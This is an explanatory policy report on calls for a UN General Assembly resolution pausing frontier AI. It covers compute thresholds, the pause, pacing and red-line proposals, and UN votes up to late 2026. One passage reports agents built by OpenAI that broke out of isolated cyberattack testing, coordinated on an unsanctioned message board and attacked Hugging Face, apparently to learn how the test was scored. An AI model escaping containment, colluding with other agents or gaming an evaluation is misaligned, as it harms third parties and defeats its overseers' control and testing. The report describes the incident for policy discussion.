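# Calls for a UN General Assembly resolution on a global pause in frontier AI development

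## What is a General Assembly resolution, and what would a pause in frontier AI mean?

A General Assembly resolution is a formal text adopted by the only United Nations (UN) body in which all 193 member states have one vote each. Campaigners, former UN officials and civil society groups have proposed that the Assembly adopt one calling for a global pause in the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A pause halts development beyond a stated limit until a set time or until set conditions are met.

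A General Assembly resolution has no parties. Some states vote for it, others vote against, abstain or stay away, and the Assembly addresses its request to all of them alike. A party is a state that has consented to the obligations in a treaty. People sometimes ask what a pause resolution would mean for "states not party to it", with China as the usual example, but that question makes sense only if governments go on to negotiate a treaty. China is a UN member with a vote in the Assembly and a permanent seat on the Security Council. The relevant questions for a resolution are whether China would support it and, if not, whether China would heed it anyway.

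### The General Assembly, the Security Council and treaties

The United Nations' official guide, *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*, describes the Assembly as the organisation's chief deliberative and policymaking organ. The United Nations Charter, the founding treaty of 1945, allows it to discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations to member states or the Security Council. States are not legally obliged to follow these recommendations. The Assembly has firmer powers over the UN's own affairs. It approves the budget, divides the cost among members and can create new bodies, a power it used in August 2025 to set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly intergovernmental dialogue on AI governance. It can therefore require a state to pay its share of the UN's expenses, but not to stop training an AI model. Gaston, Hinkhouse and Nickel (2025), in *General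 Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 79th Session*, note the International Court of Justice's view that the Assembly should refer matters that need coercive action to the Security Council.

The Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Under Article 25 of the Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, whether or not they had a seat at the time. Secretary-General António Guterres called the Council the only body with authority to adopt decisions binding on every member state (UN News, 2026). Chapter VII of the Charter gives the Council its strongest powers. Once it has found a threat to the peace, it may order measures such as cutting economic relations, and it may authorise force if it considers those measures inadequate. In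 principle, the Council could order a pause binding on all 193 member states. Such a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any permanent member can veto it, including the United States and China, the two leading AI powers.

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds those that consent to it. A government usually consents by signing the treaty and then ratifying it through the procedure its constitution lays down. As a general rule, a treaty neither harms nor benefits states outside it. *Article 34 General rule regarding third States*, a scholarly commentary on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, traces this rule to the sovereignty and independence of states. The rule has exceptions, but if 150 governments joined a pause treaty and China did not, the treaty would ordinarily bind only those 150.

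None of these routes ordinarily applies to AI companies directly. The Assembly, the Council and the parties to a treaty all deal with governments, while private firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build many of the most capable systems. A government that accepted a pause would still have to impose it domestically, by statute, licence or order. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel, told Stokel-Walker for *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026) that a few companies and the governments that host them hold the brakes.

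### Frontier AI and the counting of FLOP

Defining frontier AI as "the most capable systems at a given time" is adequate for a speech but would work poorly in a rule, because a model that meets the definition one year may fall well short of it the next. Capability is also hard to regulate in advance, since developers can't test a system properly until they have built at least part of it. A pause therefore needs a criterion that companies can check before they start work and inspectors can check afterwards.

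Training compute is a common choice. It is the total number of calculations that a developer's chips perform while producing a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOP/s measures speed, the number of these operations a chip performs each second.) A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, it processes text in small pieces called tokens and predicts the next token, and its parameters are then corrected according to the error. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two for the prediction and four for the correction.

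Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A university group that trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens uses about 10²³ FLOP, roughly 600 times less. A compute cap limits the FLOP that anyone may use to train one system. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would stop the company's project but allow the university's. The European Union's AI Act already uses that number for a milder purpose. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and it places additional duties on the developer.

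The measure is attractive because large amounts of compute are hard to get and hard to hide. If each chip in the example manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the company needs 20,000 chips running for about 87 days. It also needs a large building, a heavy electricity supply and a chip order big enough for suppliers to remember. The company can calculate the total compute in advance from its own plans.

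Compute is an imperfect measure of capability. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations, so a fixed cap allows more capable systems over time. A cap on training also doesn't limit how owners use existing models or how many copies they run.

### Four demands that are easily confused

If a company has finished one frontier model and plans another with ten times the training compute, the demand its government has accepted greatly affects what the company may do next.

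Under a pause, an AI company cannot start developing a new model that exceeds the limit. It can keep selling its old model and, depending on how the drafters set the limit, may be able to keep improving that model. The new project can go ahead when the set period ends or when someone with the authority to judge finds that the conditions have been met.

Pacing means slowing development without stopping it. A company could go ahead, but only as fast as its safety work and outside oversight allowed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did much to popularize the word. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention has time to catch up. He said explicitly that this did not mean halting training, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. His plan starts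 with outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and backed restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China. That condition is hard to reconcile with a global pause, which would apply equally to everyone.

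The difference between pacing and a pause matters when counting supporters, because none of the following statements amounts to support for a pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed pacing, though Stokel-Walker observes that they stopped short of helping to work out the details. Musk's version was looser. He thought research itself was unlikely to slow but said that companies could hold new capabilities back from public release, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In his last address to the Assembly as Secretary-General, Guterres asked for conditions that would allow "the responsible pacing of AI", as quoted in *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech* (Slodkowski, 2026).

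Red lines are bans on particular uses or behaviours, regardless of how fast AI develops overall. A government might forbid AI systems from launching nuclear weapons, or forbid developers from releasing a model that copies itself onto other people's computers without permission. The company in the example could still train its larger model, and even larger ones later, as long as it avoided the forbidden conduct. Someone can consistently support red lines and oppose a pause, or the reverse.

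Under a permanent ban, unlike a pause, development could never resume, but how much the two differ depends on how the conditions for lifting the pause are written. A pause that lasts "until independent evaluators have tested the safeguards" could end within a couple of years. If it lasts "until the system is proven safe", it may require something that nobody knows how to do, and it would then be a ban in practice, even if its sponsors never intended one. Amodei's position is some way from a permanent ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that AI carries some fixed probability of disaster and argued that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern it.

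### Why the question reached the UN in 2026

The most immediate reason was an attack on Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into it while OpenAI was testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks. (An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as running programs or sending requests over a network, without a person directing each one.) The agents were supposed to be isolated from the outside world and from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In METR's judgement, their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring worked.

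The UN's scientific panel described the incident just as the Assembly's new session opened in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Amodei cited the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, the other being that AI systems had begun to help build their successors. He warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents behaving similarly could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But the incident is better evidence for controls on testing than for a compute cap, because the agents ran on models that already existed and a ban on larger training runs would not have stopped them.

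The laboratories had also begun to halt some of their own work, which made the idea of stopping sound less outlandish. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had suspended part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks in August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September. Each company decided what to stop and when to start again, a choice that a pause agreed between governments would have to take away from them.

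At the UN itself, AI now comes up far more often in the General Debate, the annual speeches by heads of state and other representatives that open the Assembly's session. Closing the debate on 28 September 2026, Assembly President Khalilur Rahman said that 128 delegations had raised AI, up from five in 2022 (Global Issues, *The Takeaway Day 6*, 2026). That is about two-thirds of the 194 speakers, who included a few observers as well as member states. The 2022 debate took place in September, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

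The exact figure is somewhat uncertain. Anews' *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (2026) gives a preliminary count of "more than 60%" from Rahman's spokesperson and a separate tally of 122 countries. Rahman also said that more delegations had discussed AI than climate change, but his spokesperson said nearly three-quarters of speakers had mentioned climate, which would put it ahead of AI. The rise since 2022 is steep by any of these counts.

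The speakers who mentioned AI wanted different things. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported that Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it. President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea spoke about sharing the benefits fairly. President Emmanuel Macron of France called for the capacity to audit AI models and said in the same speech that his country meant to take part in the race to build them. The count of 128 measures only attention to AI, and a sponsor seeking votes for a pause would have to start almost from scratch.

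## Who has asked for a pause through the UN, and what did each ask for?

The best-known calls of the past two years come close to demanding a General Assembly resolution on a pause, but none of those described here does so. Campaigners who want development to stop have mostly addressed governments in general, and those who name an instrument ask for a binding agreement or treaty. One panel of experts wrote for the Assembly, but it asked for a special session and a convention, not a pause. Senior UN officials have asked for pacing or for common safeguards.

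### Campaigners who want development to stop

On 29 September 2026, the day after the Assembly's General Debate closed, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group, joined the call with other members of IFEX, a network of free expression organisations, and published the text in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). The signatories work on digital rights, labour, racial and gender justice, education and the environment, so the demand for a halt now has backers well outside AI safety research.

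The signatories want governments to impose a moratorium on developing, financing and selling frontier models, and to begin negotiating a binding international agreement. They want companies to stop developing, deploying and selling these models and to cooperate with independent regulators. They also want investors to pause their financing, disclose their exposure and press the companies in their portfolios to stop. None of these demands mentions the UN, and the signatories left open whether the agreement would come from a UN conference, a summit elsewhere or talks among a few governments.

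The moratorium would stay in place until five conditions are met. Independent assessors would have to certify advanced models against internationally agreed standards before release, and check that containment and shutdown mechanisms work. Companies would have to publish what they spend on development and on safety, and report serious incidents and failed tests. They would also have to carry out human rights and environmental due diligence, and their executives would face civil and criminal liability. Governments would have to prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including self-improvement that could outpace containment, and impose strict controls in critical sectors such as health and finance.

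Most of these conditions call for laws and institutions, and a government can tell whether it has created them, so they are easier to meet than a demand for proof of safety. But certification depends on international standards that governments have not yet agreed on, and a large state that disliked the draft standards could prolong the halt by refusing to accept them.

The coalition's definition of frontier AI is the weak part of its proposal. It covers advanced or autonomous models with the potential to cause severe or widespread harm but gives no figure for compute, so a developer could not easily tell in advance whether a planned model was included. The moratorium also applies to deployment and sale, so companies might have to withdraw products that people already use, as well as halt new training runs.

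The campaign group PauseAI has a more exact proposal. In a version dated October 2024, PauseAI (2024) called for a pause on training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, until developers can guarantee their safety. The pause would cover any system that has more than 10¹² parameters, takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or is expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. An international agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, would also have to approve new training runs above a much lower size. PauseAI gives the example of one billion parameters, a threshold low enough to cover many university projects.

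Developers passed the GPT-4 level long ago, so anyone adopting the proposal today would have to choose a new baseline or explain why companies may keep their existing models when nobody may train a new one that is weaker. PauseAI also accepts that researchers may never learn to align AI with human intentions. It says that governments should then never allow the training, so its pause could become a permanent ban.

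PauseAI wants a treaty that every UN member state signs, and it expects a summit of national leaders to produce it. PauseAI's *Why we need AI Safety Summits* argued that a summit is the only way to achieve a true pause. It cited the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Stockholm Convention of 2001 on long-lived toxic pollutants. Neither is a close match, since no government thought its military standing depended on refrigerants. The AI summits have disappointed PauseAI. The first, at Bletchley in Britain in 2023, produced a declaration signed by all 28 attending countries, but no treaty. France dropped the word "safety" from the name of the summit it hosted in 2025.

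In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, organised a 30-word statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, the signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights.

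That statement concerns a kind of system that does not yet exist, so a company could keep training larger models for some time before anyone could say it had broken the prohibition. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was not a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. The statement is not addressed to anyone and does not propose a legal instrument. People Matters reported that Anthony Aguirre of the institute suggested international cooperation might be modelled on the treaties on nuclear weapons or biological research. After the leaders' speeches at the UN in September 2026, *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) welcomed their calls for pacing but said that the urgency required practical solutions.

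### The proposal written for the General Assembly

In 2025 an expert panel that included Bengio reported on artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents. AGI means systems that equal or surpass human intelligence across diverse cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a review prepared for the Council in May 2026, restates the panel's five recommendations.

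The panel wanted the Assembly to hold a special session on AGI, a meeting on one subject outside the regular calendar. (Under the UN Charter, a majority of member states or the Security Council can request one.) The session would take up the other four proposals:

- a global observatory to track AGI research and give member states early warnings
- an international system of best practices and certification for secure and trustworthy AGI
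- a UN framework convention, a treaty that sets shared objectives and adds flexible protocols for managing the risks
- a study of whether a UN agency for AGI is feasible.

They do not include a pause, but the observatory and the certification system would give governments much of the information they need to decide when to begin and end one.

Glenn also listed next steps for the Council to discuss, including a draft UN resolution to set up a "Committee of the Willing" that would carry out the feasibility study. None of the other proposals described here is for a UN resolution.

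In the same review, Bengio described difficulties inside the UN's own scientific panel on AI. He said it had no working group on AGI, and that its members worried more about current harms, concentrated power, inequality and human rights. He expected the panel to mention deception by AI systems but not the loss of human control that might follow. However, ahead of the General Debate in September, the panel released a brief on AI safety and the risks of losing human control, according to ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*. Bengio's wider point still matters for drafting a resolution, because a text only about human extinction would leave out what many of the UN's own advisers care about most.

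### Red lines, pacing and the Bridgetown summit

Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the General Assembly in September 2025. Its signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with clear limits, verification and robust enforcement. The short text leaves governments to decide what the lines should be and does not include a pause. More than 200 people signed, including ten Nobel Prize winners and two former heads of state, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. Fast Company (2025) also reported that the call had 70 partner organisations and that its supporters in the industry included Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security.

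Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, wrote to governments and AI developers on 14 September 2026. He called the race towards more powerful AI "a step change towards greater existential risks" and objected that humanity depends almost entirely on a few companies to make the right choices, according to The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*. He asked states and companies to work "through multilateral fora" towards governing frontier models on the basis of human rights law. He named no forum and did not ask anyone to stop developing AI.

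Two days later, Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters, "Some call for a pause. Many call for guardrails," according to The Tribune's *Can’t afford to ignore their concerns*. He warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. In his address to the Assembly on 22 September, he called for "responsible pacing" and asked leaders to work towards a risk management framework under independent oversight, according to Cyprus Mail. This was less than a pause that governments agree and verify together, though his warning, taken alone, is a good argument for one. Asked why the gathering of world leaders could not double as an AI summit, he said there was no time to prepare one properly, but he favoured a summit "at the right moment", according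 to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*.

The framework became the main focus of the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados hosted on 23 November 2026. Addressing the conference, Guterres asked member states "to develop within the next year" a multilateral framework for AI risk management, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. In the call he announced at the close, he asked them only "to begin discussions" on one, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported. The second request commits governments to much less, since they can satisfy it by attending a meeting.

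Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists what the framework would contain: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot manage these things alone. Nothing on the list would stop a company from training a larger model. Guterres said he wanted the ability to manage AI to keep pace with the technology, and that the purpose was "not to stop innovation or spread fear".

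Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, was just as careful before the summit. He told Goldberg for *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that the approach did not amount to uniform global regulation and that countries would make different choices. He also said the framework was neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* described the hosts' closing statement as a political appeal and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The summit went no further than a request to start talks, barely five weeks before the deadline in the red lines call.

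Gill listed three occasions in 2027 when governments could take the framework further: the second UN dialogue on AI governance in New York in May, a Swiss summit in June and the G20 summit in Manchester in December. Guterres will have left office by then. Member states had not yet chosen his successor when the Bridgetown summit met, and he promised to advise that person to treat AI safety as a priority, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*.

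### The companies and their staff

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement addressed to the US government. More than 1,200 had signed within a day or so, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, the stage at which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* stressed that they were not calling for a pause or proposing to slow present models. They wanted a way to slow development to be available in case society needed to "buy time".

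Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed that statement along with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By September Amodei had moved from preparing to slow down to slowing down. His essay that month set out steps ranging from evaluators inside the companies to talks between governments, none of which requires a General Assembly vote. World leaders soon took up part of the idea. Norway and Finland initiated a declaration that included independent evaluators with sufficient access, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. The declaration did not openly suggest a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

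The industry is divided. The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Some campaigners distrust the executives who say they want to slow down. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, wrote in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that the public cannot rely on these companies to regulate themselves but should believe them about the danger. She wanted strict regulation that would also hold the companies accountable for harm they have already done. The organisations behind the September moratorium statement reasoned similarly, treating the executives' warnings as an admission that safeguards had fallen behind.

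The table sets these calls side by side.

| Call | Wanted for AI development | Addressee | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil society statement, September 2026 | Moratorium until five conditions hold | Governments, companies, investors | Binding international agreement, with no forum named |
| PauseAI, October 2024 | Pause on training systems beyond GPT-4 | Governments, meeting at a summit | Treaty for all UN member states |
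| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibition until science and the public support lifting it | None named | None named |
| Council of Presidents' panel, 2025, and review, May 2026 | Monitoring and certification, no pause | General Assembly | Special session and framework convention; a resolution only to set up a study |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | Red lines by the end of 2026, no pause | Governments | International agreement |
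| Türk's letter, September 2026 | Governance under human rights law, no pause | States and AI companies | Unspecified multilateral forums |
| Guterres, September to November 2026 | Responsible pacing and common safeguards | UN member states | Risk management framework, not a treaty |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Tools for pacing, ready for later use | US government | International effort of unspecified form |
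| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Pacing | Companies, then governments | Evaluators, shared standards, talks between governments |

### Why stop at all?

Most of those who want a pause argue that AI capabilities are growing faster than the means of controlling them, so each new generation of models arrives with less protection relative to what it can do. The UN's scientific panel shares this premise. In June 2026 it warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm" and was outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. If that is right, a halt would give scientists and governments time to catch up. The panel's warning does not show whether a halt would be better than pacing, a gentler approach with the same aim.

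Automated AI research makes the argument more urgent because, once AI systems can improve their successors with little human help, progress might accelerate so sharply that governments have no time to negotiate. The employees' paper "Pacing the Frontier" gives this as its reason for preparing in advance, but acknowledges that nobody knows how strong the effect will be. The risk estimates in circulation are personal judgements, not measurements. For example, Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

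Those calling for a pause want governments to act together because of competition. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in support of the July statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", because a company that slows down lets its rivals move ahead. PauseAI makes the same argument about countries. A company might prefer that everyone stop but keep going while it expects its rivals to continue.

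The civil society coalition also objects to a handful of private companies deciding how much danger the public should accept. That objection would hold even if the companies judged the danger correctly, and it is the best argument for using the UN in particular. At Bridgetown, Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first dialogue on AI governance in July had never before taken part in any discussion of AI.

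The extent of public support is less certain. The campaign group PauseAI cites American polls in which 64 to 69 per cent supported a pause, but it chose which polls to cite, and they date from 2024 or earlier. A 2025 NBC News poll, reported by People Matters, found Americans almost evenly split on whether AI would make their lives better (44 per cent) or worse (42 per cent).

### What a pause might cost

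Diplomats most often object that a pause would give up AI's benefits. Rein Tammsaar, co-chair of the UN dialogue in July, called the risks "very real" but said that governments should not "stop the innovation" (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Guterres has said that AI could compress decades of development into years. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued at Bridgetown that AI needed to spread faster, especially in the global South. A government that has barely begun to use AI may well see a pause as an idea rich countries came up with after they had already benefited.

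Supporters reply that most of those benefits don't depend on the next frontier model. PauseAI would exempt narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, and hospitals and weather services could keep using the general models they already have. This argument works well for a limit on training but badly for the civil society moratorium, which also covers deployment and sale. Even a pause on training alone would delay any treatment or discovery that needed a more capable system, and the loss would grow each year. A review date would help limit that loss.

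Another worry is a sudden catch-up when the pause ends. Suppose governments stop all frontier training for three years, and each year researchers halve the computation needed for a given result while chipmakers double the number of chips. Developers would then restart with eight times the chips and methods eight times as efficient, giving the first new models 64 times the effective compute of the last old ones. Without the pause, the same growth would have come in smaller steps, with some chance to test and adapt after each. The growth rates are invented, but the mechanism is real. A compute cap would make the jump smaller, because developers could use better methods while the cap lasted, and only the eightfold growth in chips would arrive at once.

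PauseAI acknowledges that a badly designed pause can backfire. It suggests limiting the publication of more efficient training methods and restraining advances in chips, so that less effective compute builds up during the pause. Governments would then have to police scientific publishing, by means PauseAI compares to those they use against illegal pornography. Lifting the pause gradually would be far less intrusive. In the example, regulators could let effective compute double every six months, which would spread the 64-fold increase over three years. This would require an authority able to license individual training runs. PauseAI also proposes such an authority, but a General Assembly resolution could not give it binding power over companies.

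The hardest objection to answer is that a developer might cheat. If most developers stop and one carries on in secret, that one gains the lead, and it may be the one that cares least about safety. Guterres uses the same reasoning when he complains about unverifiable and uneven pauses, as does Amodei when he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the democracies. In 2024 PauseAI could still describe the United States as home to virtually all the leading AI companies, so an American pause alone might have achieved a good deal. It would achieve much less if a strong Chinese industry carried on.

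PauseAI lists several ways to verify a pause, including chip tracking, inspections of data centres and chip factories, energy monitoring and rewards for whistleblowers. It also notes that a small number of firms control the supply of advanced chips. As long as frontier training needs thousands of those chips, a secret programme would be difficult to hide. This may change, because PauseAI expects that developers will one day be able to train potentially superintelligent models for a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on consumer hardware, and inspectors could not search every home and office. Verification therefore supports a pause of a few years much better than an indefinite one. It also requires states to admit inspectors, and a recommendation from the Assembly cannot compel them to do so.

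Gill said before the Bridgetown summit that risks arise wherever people deploy AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions, not only in a few laboratories in the United States and China. A training pause would not address fraud or surveillance that relies on models already in use. The civil society coalition tried to address this by adding due diligence and sector controls to its proposed moratorium. These additions make the demand more relevant to countries without frontier laboratories, but they also give every government more conditions to dispute before development could resume.

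## What have governments said and voted on AI at the UN?

As far as public reports show, no member state had introduced a General Assembly resolution calling for a pause in frontier AI development by late November 2026. The Assembly has addressed AI repeatedly since 2024, but its texts deal with access to the technology, its military use and how the UN itself studies and discusses it. In September 2026, the United States raised the idea of a pause in the Security Council and rejected it.

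The votes on those texts are still the best guide to how governments would receive a pause resolution. A vote makes a government take a side, while a minister can praise restraint in a speech without committing the government to anything. They are an imperfect guide because no government has yet had to vote on a text asking companies on its own territory to stop work.

### From consensus to recorded votes

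The Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, Resolution 78/265, on 21 March 2024. The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 states co-sponsored the text. It was adopted by consensus, which means only that no member objected strongly enough to demand a vote. The resolution covers civilian AI and is mostly about using safe and trustworthy systems for economic development, but in one paragraph the Assembly called on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights.

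No later Assembly text on civilian AI comes closer than this one to a request to stop. But it is a loosely worded red line rather than a pause, because it restricts the use of particular systems, not the training of new ones.

Just over three months later, China led its own resolution, 78/311, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. It too passed without a vote, and Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* reports that 140 countries backed it. The United States wanted the Assembly to endorse trustworthy AI and China wanted wider access, but in 2024 each accepted the other's text.

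The consensus lasted through August 2025, when the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set the terms for the 40-member scientific panel on AI and the yearly dialogue on AI governance. Spain and Costa Rica had steered the negotiations. The European Union was pleased that nobody had forced a vote. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, was more guarded, saying that the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but still demanded capacity-building and a real part in the process, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

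Six months later, on 12 February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, in a recorded vote that the United States had demanded. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did Russia and China. The US representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا* reported that the United States also said it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

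The result slightly overstates support for the panel. Another 72 members did not vote, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to one expert, whom Russia had nominated. The United States opposed the panel even though the panel can only summarise research, so a pause resolution seems unlikely to win its vote, however soft the wording.

### The Russian draft of November 2026

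Governments divided far more evenly over a text that Russia introduced in the autumn of 2026. On 24 November the Second Committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. (All 193 members sit on this committee, which prepares the Assembly's decisions on economic and financial questions.) Russian outlets report 42 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on the UN's press release, reports 47, but it gives the same number for a separate vote on trade, so the 47 may belong only to that vote. The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December.

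The draft's title, as reported in 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), refers to support for the scientific panel and the global dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Its 13 paragraphs affirm a central role for the UN in discussing civilian AI and call for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. According to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a Russian state media report, the draft also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations and calls for wider access for developing countries. Neither account mentions a limit on how powerful AI systems may be.

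Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) reported that Brazil, Egypt, India, Iran, Qatar and China were among the 79. Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay voted against. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that Western countries had used pretexts to delay decisions, particularly on sharing technology. His opponents complained mostly about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and the United Kingdom said the vote showed a lack of consensus. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

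Chumakov's explanation is incomplete. China's 2024 resolution also concerned access for developing countries, and nobody demanded a vote on it. Much had changed in the meantime, including the American administration, but the draft probably lost more votes because of Russia's isolation since its invasion of Ukraine and the dispute over process than because of its subject. A pause resolution sponsored by one of the rival camps may likewise lose the votes of states that could have accepted the same text from Costa Rica.

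Even some states outside the Western group had reservations. Mexico voted in favour but asked members to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second dialogue, due in 2027.

### Votes on military AI

The First Committee, which deals with disarmament and security, votes on AI every autumn, and its resolutions come closer to calling for restraint. Austria leads one on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. In 2025 that resolution won 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on such weapons. The next one had the support of 163 states, according to the coalition's announcement, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous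 weapons*. Despite these majorities, UN discussions on regulating AI-based weapons had slipped to 2028, 72news.ru noted in November 2026.

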